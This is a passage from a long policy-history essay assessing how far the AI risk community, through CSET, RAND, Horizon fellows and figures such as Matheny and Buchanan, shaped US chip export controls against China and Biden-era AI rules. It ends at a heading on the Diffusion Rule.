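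By then the White House had abandoned the two-generation goal as too modest. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States could no longer settle for being a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies and "must maintain as large a lead as possible", according to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*. He was speaking at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Schmidt clearly had access, but Sullivan's aim was more aggressive than the one Schmidt's commission had recommended.

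One of the conciliatory recommendations was also carried out in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The commission may have mattered as much for the people who passed through it. Matheny joined the White House in the same month that the report came out. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the commission's staff, later told Congress that he had helped to develop export control policy at the White House and elsewhere (McGuire (2025), *Protecting the Foundation*). This is good evidence that the commission's ideas had a route into policy, though NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director* thanks federal departments and agencies for lending civilian and military personnel, who would have had government careers anyway.

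### The charge of self-interest

Critics of the commission have mostly objected to its ties to industry, and Transformer calls it "stacked with industry insiders". Its members included serving executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and it told the Pentagon to buy more commercial technology. In December 2022 those four companies won shares of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. But the Pentagon had been planning a large cloud purchase since 2017, so the companies would have been competing for its business even without the commission.

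CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and investment funds he supported had put money into dozens of AI companies while he chaired the commission, and that he had not publicly disclosed those investments. Senator Elizabeth Warren then wrote to the defence secretary about his possible conflicts of interest. Schmidt's spokesperson replied that he had followed all the rules while on the commission. The rules did not require him to publish his holdings, so he could have followed them without disclosing the investments.

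Defenders of such appointments usually argue that in 2018 most people who understood modern AI worked for a few companies, so a commission without them would have known too little. That is a fair reason to hear from executives, but a weaker one for letting them vote on spending their employers could profit from.

The report's content also fits commercial interest fairly well. The commissioners asked for public money and more government buying, and they resisted controls that would hurt American chip sales. They were toughest on lithography machines, whose main makers, ASML and Nikon, are Dutch and Japanese. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a patriotic chip strategist might have made the same recommendations, but the commissioners could have made them without any belief about AI catastrophe.

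### Was Schmidt a safety advocate?

Critics of longtermism often count Schmidt as one of its allies, with some reason. He wrote a book about AI with Henry Kissinger in 2021, his philanthropies have funded AI safety research, and in May 2023 he said publicly that AI posed an existential risk. Jacobin's 2023 article also mentions his support for Future Forward, a political fund partly funded by Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor. But that fund existed to elect Democrats, and many of its donors had no interest in AI risk.

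The timing of Schmidt's statements is evidence against counting him as an AI safety advocate. In May 2018, three months before Congress created the commission, he told a technology conference in Paris that Elon Musk was "exactly wrong" in his warnings about AI. Most of the evidence that Schmidt was concerned about catastrophe comes from after the commission finished its work.

Schmidt modeled SCSP on the Special Studies Project, which Kissinger directed in the 1950s to try to explain the challenges of the early Cold War to Americans. This suggests that Schmidt saw himself as working in that tradition. In SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, Kissinger compares the two projects, saying that both responded to competition with a rival power and rapid technological change.

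Up to 2021, then, Schmidt is better described as someone who saw AI as a source of national power that America should develop first. He may well have become sincerely worried later, but that cannot explain recommendations he had already made. The broad definition of the AI risk community would still include him, even though he had recently dismissed the community's central fear. Under that definition, the commission, which he chaired, would be largely the community's work.

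### What Matheny could have added

The content test is to identify which parts of the report would be missing without Matheny and other risk-minded members. Four parts look like candidates.

The community favoured measures like the talks on crisis stability, but the commission was required by law to study escalation, and human control of nuclear weapons was already American policy. The call for more reliable AI could have come from Horvitz or from the Pentagon, which had adopted its own principles for AI in 2020. The report also says that biosecurity must become a "top-tier priority". Matheny had worked on biosecurity, and effective altruists had long considered it neglected, but the commissioners were writing during a pandemic.

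The equipment controls are the best candidate. The *Blueprint for Action* relies on a January 2021 policy brief by Saif Khan of CSET, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, for its account of which machines can make which chips, and again when it suggests etching tools as a further target. Like the *Blueprint*, the brief recommends both limiting China's access and funding research at home. Nine months earlier, Khan and Flynn (2020) had reported that China made only about 2% of the world's chipmaking equipment and could not replace essential imports if the United States and its allies withheld them. Carrick Flynn had come to CSET from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Matheny had also worked.

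This is direct evidence that CSET shaped the proposal, but only in its details. The same document cites the Trump administration's pressure on the Dutch, which had begun before CSET opened. Without Matheny, the commission would probably still have endorsed a ban on the most advanced lithography machines. It is less clear that it would have added the older immersion machines or worked out so precisely why three governments had to act together.

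Nearly everything else would have survived, including the warning about China, the spending targets, the military deadlines and the subsidies for chip factories. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, which opposed the report, noted that it reinforced a view of China that senior policymakers in both parties already held. The community therefore bears very little responsibility for the race talk, acceleration and military adoption in the commission's advice. It bears more for denial, which included the equipment controls, one of the few major proposals that the government later adopted.

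## The October 2022 chip controls

The commission had wanted strict controls on the machines that make chips and had warned against sweeping controls on the chips themselves. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration imposed both kinds of control on all of China. Several of the officials who designed the policy had come from CSET, which Open Philanthropy had paid to create. If the AI risk community was responsible for any large part of Washington's race posture, it was most likely these controls.

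### The case for computing power

Open Philanthropy launched CSET in early 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant to Georgetown University. Few think tanks start with nearly that much. Jason Matheny was the founding director. CSET worked on security and emerging technology in general, and it hired many people who had no connection with effective altruism.

Its most influential idea was that, of the three things modern AI needs (data, algorithms and computing power), a government could best control computing power. Many people in Washington worried most about data, because China had a huge population and weak privacy rules. Ben Buchanan, a CSET researcher, argued in Foreign Affairs in summer 2020 that the government should worry less about data and concentrate on computing power. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, but advanced chips are physical goods that only a few companies can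 make, so a government with leverage over those companies can decide who gets them.

The technical evidence came from scaling laws. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview on ChinaTalk, a podcast about technology and China, Buchanan says the strongest signal was a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and the team that later founded Anthropic. They trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each predicted text. Every tenfold increase in computing power cut a standard measure of prediction error by about 11%, and the trend held across the range they tested. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced that May, suggested that these modest gains in prediction added up to striking new abilities.

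People worried about AI catastrophe thought the same facts could be used to oversee AI development. If dangerous systems need thousands of scarce chips, an authority that tracks the chips can find out who is able to build such systems, require safety tests first, or check that countries are keeping a treaty. This approach became known as compute governance. A government that can supervise chip buyers can also block sales to them, though compute governance does not imply that any particular country should go without chips.

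Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn made the other half of the argument in their 2020 work on China's dependence on foreign chipmaking machines. According to The Wire China, an online magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, Khan, Buchanan and their CSET colleague Tarun Chhabra co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten their control over chips and chipmaking equipment. The legal method came from the Trump administration. Chris McGuire, then leading research for the AI commission, told the magazine that the administration had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off".

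### From Georgetown to the White House

Matheny became a deputy assistant to the president in 2021, with roles in both the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and several former officials described him to The Wire China as a key architect of the controls. Buchanan, Khan and McGuire also joined the White House staff. Flynn instead ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 and lost the Democratic primary.

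Only Matheny clearly fits the narrow definition of an AI safety advocate. Chhabra had worked at the Brookings Institution, and he usually explains the controls in terms of China's plans for war. He now runs national security policy at Anthropic, but he took that job after leaving government, so it is weak evidence of what he believed in 2021. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he took up AI in 2014 and 2015 because he found it intriguing, and that the scaling laws later convinced him it was important for international affairs.

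The new officials' boss, Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan, was receptive. He says in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that he saw competition with China as a defining feature of geopolitics from the beginning, and that he created the NSC's technology directorate from scratch. The Wire China reports that during the presidential transition, the future White House team was told to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. It calls the ban on AI chips a "critical extension" of that plan.

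Chivvis and Hsia (2026) reconstruct the next steps in *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* from interviews with 33 former officials. By summer 2021 the technology directorate had settled its approach in a strategy paper, which the cabinet-level Principals Committee approved. A plan for the first controls was ready by late 2021. Chivvis and Hsia warn that their interviewees may have flattered themselves, a particular risk with a policy that later looked farsighted.

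Accounts seem to conflict over when Biden approved the controls. The Wire China says he had signed off by early 2022, whereas Chivvis and Hsia describe high-level deliberation that delayed the plan until October. Both could be true if Biden approved the policy in principle and his officials then spent months arguing over its details. An anecdote in The Wire China supports this reading. Two people told the magazine that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States would not use the direct product rule against Russia "if we're planning to do this to China". The White House was therefore already planning to use the rule against the whole country, and Biden probably approved the policy in principle within weeks of that party.

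Matheny left the White House in June 2022 to run RAND. He was there for the strategy paper, the first plan and, if this dating is right, the president's approval, but he left before officials settled the final text. The controls went ahead without him, but this is a poor test of whether they depended on him, because the main decision had already been made and his former CSET colleagues were still in their jobs.

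### Commerce, Treasury and the chip companies

The Commerce Department had to write and enforce the rule, but the White House pushed for it. According to WIRED, the White House side took the plan to Alan Estevez over breakfast. Estevez was a Pentagon veteran who became head of export controls at Commerce in spring 2022. In the dispute that followed, according to Chivvis and Hsia, the agencies agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about their scope. The NSC, Pentagon, State Department and Energy Department wanted to go further than Commerce, the trade representative and, above all, the Treasury.

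Treasury officials thought China would catch up whatever Washington did. They wanted its AI to depend on American technology for as long as possible, to give the United States leverage in later negotiations. They thought a ban would push Beijing to build its own industry, which might leave China equally capable and no longer dependent. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, leaned toward the same view. The NSC replied that Beijing was already trying to replace American suppliers. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra summarizes Chinese industrial policy as "buy it until you can make it" and challenges his critics to name a sector in which keeping China dependent on American products has worked.

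Chip companies lobbied hard against the plan. One NSC official told Chivvis and Hsia that Nvidia ran a "scorched-earth campaign". Chivvis and Hsia think the makers of chipmaking equipment were more supportive, but The Wire China reports that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research hired a well-known Washington lobbyist and flooded Congress and federal agencies with letters against the restrictions. Companies may have encouraged race talk in other years, but they did not cause these controls and were among the main obstacles to them.

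Biden sided with the NSC, within limits. Former officials told The Wire China that he wanted the controls to be "surgical", although he told his team to "go for the jugular" on technological competition with China more broadly.

On 2 August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises around the island. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's most powerful chip, the H100, which was about to enter full production. On 26 August the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H100 or its predecessor, the A100, to China or Russia. The news came out a few days later. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, it caused weeks of confusion because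 the rest of the policy was still secret.

Sullivan gave the public rationale on 16 September, in his speech abandoning the two-generation goal. Kevin Wolf, the former export control official, called the speech "transformational" in a ChinaTalk discussion soon afterwards.

Chivvis and Hsia give a technical reason for abandoning the old goal. Someone training an AI model can divide the work among many chips. If an older chip does a quarter as much work as a new one, four older chips can roughly replace it, though they cost more and use more electricity. A determined government could pay for this, so a lag of two generations might not hold its AI back much. This reasoning applies only to large-scale computing, since a missile designer who needs one fast chip cannot use many slow ones instead.

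Chhabra gives a reason unrelated to AI. He told ChinaTalk that the two-generation goal became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no major enemy, and that CoCom had never aimed to keep the Soviets just two generations behind. If China was now preparing to fight the United States, he argued, the Cold War approach made sense again. Brookings' *Global China* (2022) records a public event a week before the rule came out, where he said controls should target technologies that were hard to copy and that firms in other countries would not sell instead. He mentioned AI only in passing there and did not mention AGI.

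### What the rule restricted

The best-known part of the rule applied to chips that met thresholds for both processing performance and interconnect speed. Processing performance was calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on, and the threshold was a score of 4,800 or more. The threshold for interconnect speed, the rate at which the chip could exchange data with other chips, was 600 gigabytes per second.

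Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length largely cancels this out. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and its score is the same either way:

$$312\times 16 = 624\times 8 = 4{,}992.$$

That was 4% above the threshold. The A100's main link to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the second limit, so officials evidently set the limits with this chip in mind.

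Nvidia responded in November 2022 with the A800, which had the same processing performance as the A100 but a slower link between chips. It later did the same with the H100, producing the H800.

| Chip | Performance score (limit 4,800) | Main link, GB per second (limit 600) | Restricted in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
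| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

The ban applied only to chips that met both of two criteria, and the A800 met just one because its link to other chips was slower. The effect of the slower link on performance depended on the task. Suppose, with invented figures, that each step of a training run takes one second of calculation, after which the chip must exchange 60 gigabytes of data. The exchange takes 0.10 seconds on an A100 and 0.15 seconds on an A800, so the whole step takes 1.10 seconds on the A100 and 1.15 seconds on the A800, and the Chinese buyer's training run takes less than 5% longer.

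Sullivan now accepts that the interconnect threshold "didn't make sense". Buchanan says he would have started with performance density, the measure that replaced it a year later. In the meantime, Chinese companies could legally buy chips almost as useful as the ones Washington had banned.

The direct product rule extended the ban to TSMC and other foreign chipmakers. A separate clause restricted chips and other parts for any Chinese supercomputer that could reach 100 petaflops at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. Double precision means 64-bit numbers, which scientists use when small errors would ruin a simulation.

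The other half of the policy restricted manufacturing. Unlike the SMIC listing, it applied to every factory in China that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or advanced memory chips. American companies needed a license to supply these factories, and regulators would deny it by default if the factory was Chinese-owned. American citizens and residents also needed a license to help such factories, and American engineers soon began leaving Chinese plants.

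### The Dutch and the Japanese

American equipment controls were of limited use while Chinese factories could buy from ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan. The administration could have used the direct product rule here too, because foreign machines contain American technology, but it chose to negotiate. Talks had dragged on for months when the administration published its own rule. Estevez called going first a "down payment" to show the allies that the United States would bear some of the cost.

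In January 2023 Sullivan separately hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts, and by the end of the month both governments had agreed to restrict their own companies. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told The Wire China that Japan mainly wanted to keep China from developing military AI, but that "it is obvious that we are following American footsteps".

The officials most convinced of AI's importance did not get the policy they would have chosen on allied restrictions. These were narrower than the American ones, and ChinaTalk's host pointed out to Buchanan that exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls took effect. Buchanan said he would have been more aggressive. His view had always been "maximalist", but Sullivan had to balance AI against retaliation, alliances and the economy. Sullivan says his colleagues generally agreed that they should try to persuade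 the allies before forcing them.

### What officials were afraid of

In August 2025, former officials gave WIRED several motives for the controls. Some had thought that AGI might be close and that China must not get it first. Others had worried about particular AI capabilities, a concern that did not depend on AGI. Still others had been thinking about hypersonic weapons, which engineers design with the help of supercomputers. That last concern had already led the Commerce Department to put seven Chinese supercomputing organizations on the Entity List in April 2021 for supporting military modernization.

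Chivvis and Hsia give AGI a larger role, reporting that Biden officials saw restrictions as essential to winning the race to it. They also say the NSC team assumed an exponential relationship between computing power and AI capabilities, so that small restrictions imposed early would have large effects later. The published scaling laws did not establish an exponential relationship. Under those laws, ten times the computing power reduced error by 11%, a steeply diminishing return, and the officials were betting that small reductions in error would keep producing large gains in ability.

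Buchanan says the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He notes that the administration justified them by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and says everything in that justification was true. Chhabra remembers a different emphasis, and told ChinaTalk that AI model development was "a big focus" in 2022 and that nuclear modelling was simply the easiest thing for people to understand. He added that weapons designers did not need enough chips for the controls to affect them much.

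The thresholds support Chhabra. Nuclear simulations traditionally rely on double-precision arithmetic, and the A100 performs at most 19.5 trillion double-precision operations a second. Multiplying that by 64 bits gives a score of 1,248, far below the threshold of 4,800. The A100 met the threshold only because of its speed at the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Officials who cared mainly about warheads would have had little reason to write the chip clause this way, and the separate supercomputer clause shows that the rule's drafters knew how to set a limit on double-precision speed.

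Buchanan may be right that a sensible official could have supported the rule without believing in AGI, but that concerns whether the policy was justified, while the critics' charge is about who wanted it and why. In 2022, believing that computing power would determine who led in AI was reason enough to want the chip clause, and some of its designers also expected AGI. Few people in government believed either. Buchanan describes the group as small and says Sullivan gave it "a lot of rope" while the White House was preoccupied with the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

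### The charge against CSET

Jacobin's two articles rely on CSET's funding and its staff's moves to the White House, which at the time mostly showed that CSET had access. Later interviews make the case considerably stronger, because former officials now confirm that people from CSET designed the controls and pushed them through the government. Gregory Allen, now at the think tank CSIS, told The Wire China that CSET and the AI commission were the two most influential outside institutions on the subject. Allen had co-written the 2017 Belfer study for Matheny, so he knew these people well, but he may also be inclined to think they mattered.

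Jacobin goes too far in suggesting that former CSET staff could dictate the policy. They had to persuade a sceptical Treasury and a reluctant Commerce Department, and they argued unsuccessfully for harsher treatment of foreign equipment makers. Matheny may be a longtermist, but there is little evidence that Chhabra or McGuire were more concerned with the distant future than with China's military.

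The Cairo Review of Global Affairs, a journal of the American University in Cairo, more cautiously names compute governance as one of two sources of the controls, which leaves room for other people with other motives. In Chivvis and Hsia's report, a former official compared the policy to "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers", under which large clusters of advanced chips would operate only in trusted countries. That is close to what advocates of compute governance had in mind, but their version would also have supervised American companies, whereas the October rule placed no limits on how Americans trained AI.

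CSET's defenders reply that it often calmed fears about China. In December 2019 its researchers estimated that the Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research the previous year, far less than some American officials had been claiming. CSET also included sceptics of export controls. In *Export Controls for AI*, an interview published a month after the rule, Schneider (2022) introduces two of its fellows, Emily Weinstein and Tim Hwang, who had asked in a paper whether the government's goals were clear.

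This is a good reply to anyone who says CSET was founded to stir up hostility to China. It is a weaker answer to the causal claim, because accurate analysis can persuade officials more than alarm does. In his 2020 essay, for example, Buchanan told readers to worry less about Chinese data but also gave them a better reason to withhold chips.

### Without the advocates

The equipment controls would probably have come anyway. The Trump administration and the AI commission had already laid the groundwork, and Biden's team had orders to work on them before it took office. Sullivan told The Wire China that Trump's officials started the technology restrictions and that "we really built it out into a full strategy". Republicans in Congress wanted even more restrictions.

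The details that CSET's researchers supplied may still have led to broader controls sooner. A reasonable guess is that the United States had an 80% chance of adopting serious countrywide equipment controls by the end of 2024 without those details and a 95% chance with them. The earlier formula then gives the researchers about 16% of the responsibility.

The AI chip ban had much weaker precedents, since earlier chip restrictions had targeted particular organizations and the AI commission had advised against anything so sweeping. Hawks worried about hypersonic weapons could have kept restricting one laboratory at a time. The economic agencies were sceptical, and the industry was furious. In 2022 the main people in government with both a reason and a plan to ban AI chips were a small group who believed in scaling, most of whom had come through CSET.

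Without CSET, somebody else would quite likely have proposed a ban in 2023 or 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months politicians of both parties were paying attention to AI, and any hawk could see that Chinese companies were buying thousands of American chips to build it. If, for illustration, the chance of a countrywide ban by October 2022 was 20% without CSET and 90% with it, the group has about 78% of the responsibility for there being a ban by that date. If the chances by the end of 2024 were 65% and 95%, its share of the responsibility for there being a ban by then is about 32%.

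These percentages are guesses, and someone who thinks Sullivan would have settled on AI chips on his own should lower them. They cover the whole group around CSET, which is the broad definition of the AI risk community. The narrow definition includes only Matheny's work and Open Philanthropy's money. Without them, Chhabra and Buchanan, who had careers of their own, might well have reached the White House anyway, but Khan's detailed study of the supply chain would have been harder to fund, and fewer people would have entered government with a plan already worked out. The narrow share is therefore smaller, perhaps by half, but still far from zero.

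The time gained was also worth less than it appears. If the advocates brought the ban forward by a year or two, China could still legally buy the A800 and H800 for a year of that period. The early start did put the legal framework in place before most of the world was paying attention, and it made later tightening easier. But a better-drafted ban in late 2023 might have withheld nearly as many chips from China.

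### Whether withholding chips is racing

Denying China chips does not by itself make American developers go faster, and the October rule gave them no money, electricity or exemption from regulation. People worried about AI catastrophe could therefore support the rule for the reason Aschenbrenner later gave, that a healthy lead leaves time for safety work. Chhabra also wants a wide lead, for strategic reasons, and says that the United States "shouldn't try to make this a close race".

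A large lead only helps safety if the leader is willing to give up some of it by slowing down. The controls did not require this, and Sullivan's stated goal made it harder. A government that wants to stay two generations ahead can stop once it has that lead, but one that wants "as large of a lead as possible" never has time to spare. Weakening Chinese competitors also did nothing to slow the race among American companies.

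The controls may have slightly increased the supply of chips in the United States, so the claim that denying chips to China does not speed up American AI isn't quite true either. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so it could sell American buyers the ones it did not sell to China. The controls clearly didn't leave Nvidia short of money. The Wire China reports that its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024 while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%, which means that its total revenue grew nearly fivefold.

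The larger effect was probably on how each country saw the other. NSC officials knew that the controls would damage relations with Beijing and judged the security benefit worth it. China already wanted its own chip industry, but the controls forced its companies to help build one, and Beijing later restricted exports of minerals that American manufacturers needed. Biden and Xi still met in Bali five weeks after the rule came out and agreed to open a high-level channel between their advisers. But the United States had now told China, in regulations with numerical limits, that it intended to hold back Chinese AI as a whole. This was a racing policy because it aimed to keep the United States ahead, even though it worked by slowing China.

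## RAND, the Horizon fellows and Biden's later AI rules, 2023–2025

The AI risk community had its best access to Washington in the two years after the first chip controls. By the spring after ChatGPT's release, many officials who had never worked on AI needed people who had. Open Philanthropy was already paying for some people with that experience, and Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) traced where they worked.

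RAND had become one centre of this network after Jason Matheny left the White House to run it. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, and in May another $10 million for biosecurity. Matheny could spend both grants at his discretion. CSET had received a further $42 million from the foundation in 2021.

Open Philanthropy effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, in 2022. Horizon recruits people with technical knowledge and pays their salaries while they work as fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, as the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard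 Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

### What the network asked for

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. She also thought its favourite proposal, which would require companies to get a government licence to develop advanced AI, would entrench the biggest companies. Neither she nor the other critics Politico quoted were worried about a new Cold War.

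Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked alongside Matheny in the White House, wrote an AI licensing plan in spring 2023. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked another group of recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made that request because the plan was unfinished. Licensing would have slowed American developers at least a little. It was the network's most distinctive goal, but Congress passed no such law while Biden was in office, even though the network had fellows in the relevant Senate offices.

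Some evidence connects the fellows to China policy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* identified two such fellows in Horizon's own published profiles. One had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other had worked at the Commerce Department's export control bureau, studying whether such controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for the best chips. Banks was a China hawk anyway, and his office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

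Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told Politico that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 casts some doubt on the claim about screening. It said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity. The operation was not very secret, since Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's website, although Lazzaro (2023) called the influence covert in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

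Host offices could also influence their fellows. The House Science Committee said its Horizon fellow worked on the committee's priorities, which included "American competitiveness". The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. A fellow who came to Washington worried about AI catastrophe could easily spend the year helping the United States compete with China because the host office wanted that.

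### How Buchanan came to the White House

Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, the CSET researcher who had argued for concentrating on computing power, under the same 1970 law, according to government records reported in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026). Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers paid for his work at the White House. Open Philanthropy had provided most of CSET's funding.

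The article also raises a possible conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government, and Anthropic later supported the chip controls. The article acknowledges that donors often back people who already agree with them. Buchanan responded to the suggestion that he served AI safety donors by saying that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He then mentioned competition with China before safety, saying he had worked his entire career to ensure that the United States, and not China, led the world in AI, and that the technology was safe.

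Who hired Buchanan matters more to the question of responsibility than his salary. He might have reached the White House without Matheny, but Matheny brought him in, which somewhat raises Matheny's share of responsibility for the 2022 chip controls, even under the narrow definition. Buchanan stayed after Matheny left and finished as the White House special adviser for AI.

### The executive order

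Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It covered subjects from housing to health care, but the dispute over RAND concerns section 4, on safety. This section required companies to tell the government when they were training a very large model, how they were protecting it and what their safety tests had found. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations in total.

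An H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose a company used 10,000 of them and got 40% of their top speed. It would reach the threshold after

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10{,}000\times 0.4\times 9.9\times 10^{14}}\approx 2.5\times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 290 days. Only the largest developers could train on that scale, and probably no existing model had crossed the line. For legal authority the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the president direct industry for national defence. A safety rule for American companies thus rested on national security powers.

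Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that October that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", which he expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. Think-tank leaders like to tell their staff that their work matters, and "informed" can mean very little. Politico later reported, more specifically, that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, according to a letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), whose senior Republican, Ted Cruz, was investigating the order. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

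The letter also points out that the order contains all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee. This is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than the reported drafts, because Alstott testified on 19 September, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order. If RAND was already sending drafts to the White House, he may have known what was in it. If the report about the drafts is right, RAND directly shaped the part of the order that the AI risk community cared about most.

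RAND did not cause Biden's 2023 AI order. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, led the work, and *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile published that week, portrays him as concerned mainly with social media. He feared that Washington would fail on AI as it had on Facebook, and voice cloning kept him up at night. He said the White House was "just as worried about what scammers can do" as about home-made bioweapons. Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quotes Politico's judgement that the order's huge scope was an attempt to "paper over" tension between rival factions. RAND's section represented one of those factions.

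As a guess, a compulsory reporting rule had a 50% chance of being adopted without RAND and a 90% chance with it, which would make RAND about 44% responsible for the rule. But reporting to the government does not make anyone build AI faster, so that share does not count as responsibility for racing.

### The same people

The order also commissioned a national security memorandum on AI, which the White House published in October 2024. The memorandum's purpose was much closer to racing, as it directed defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the new general-purpose models and ordered a study of how to supply enough electricity for American data centres.

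In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview six weeks before Biden left office, Gregory Allen asked Buchanan about the contrast between the memorandum and the earlier documents. A speaker at the same event had said they might have come from two different administrations. Buchanan answered that the policy was consistent and "was written by the same people." He said, "You can go faster when you go safer," and gave the example of early railways, which had many accidents until companies and the government agreed on safety standards. Trains then became both safer and faster.

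This argument is reasonable for ordinary accidents, because engineers can study one crash and prevent the next. It is much weaker when the worry is losing control of an AI system, since there may be no second attempt. It also assumes that safety work always ends in permission to continue. People who think some systems should not be built at all cannot treat safety as a way of going faster.

By then Buchanan was working directly to speed up AI development. The White House had brought AI companies, chipmakers and utilities together in September 2024 to find out what was holding up construction, and he said officials were processing permits faster as a result. He expected the Trump administration to share several of his aims, including "making sure the Chinese don't build this technology on their own". He described the government's AI Safety Institute, which tested new models from OpenAI and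 Anthropic before release, as entirely voluntary and "totally non-regulatory".

Nobody has documented a role for RAND or the Horizon fellows in the memorandum comparable to their reported role in section 4. But Buchanan had come to the White House through CSET, and in 2024 he was helping to speed up US AI development and military adoption as well as to deny China the technology. If the AI risk community is defined broadly, his work counts against it. Under the narrow definition, it is doubtful that he belongs to the community.

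### Tightening the chip rules

Within weeks of the 2022 chip rule, Nvidia found that it could escape the ban by slowing the link between chips. The Commerce Department closed this loophole on 17 October 2023. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, regulators stopped using interconnect speed to decide which chips were restricted and added a measure of performance density, which is a chip's performance score divided by its area. Without the density measure, a designer could have divided one banned chip into several smaller ones that each scored below 4,800. Now a chip scoring as little as 1,600 could fall under the rule if it was dense enough. The department also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through third parties.

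Matheny was presumably referring to this update when he mentioned new export controls. RAND may well have helped with it, but by 2023 the policy hardly needed outside advocates. The problem was obvious from Nvidia's product list. In September Huawei had also embarrassed the administration by releasing a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, well beyond what the 2022 rule was supposed to allow Chinese factories to make. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had leaned towards the sceptics in 2022, but now she warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Given her commitment, the chance of an update without RAND was probably above 90%.

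The next large round of export controls came on 2 December 2024 and covered high-bandwidth memory. A processor can work only as fast as memory supplies it with data. High-bandwidth memory supplies data faster because its layers are stacked and the stack sits beside the processor. CSIS puts the increase in speed at more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes a second to 3,350. Chinese companies had not mastered making the better grades, and Huawei's best AI chips depended on memory from Samsung.

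The same round applied the direct product rule to chipmaking machines from many countries, a step the administration had avoided in 2022, and added 140 companies to the Entity List. It also dealt with a problem at SMIC, where an overhead track carried silicon wafers between an advanced factory the rules covered and an older one they did not.

Buchanan, one of the main designers of the original policy, told Allen that he had not worked on the December rule. The government continued in the same direction without his involvement, which suggests that denial had become ordinary government business. This is limited evidence, because other people from CSET had remained in the administration.

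### The Diffusion Rule

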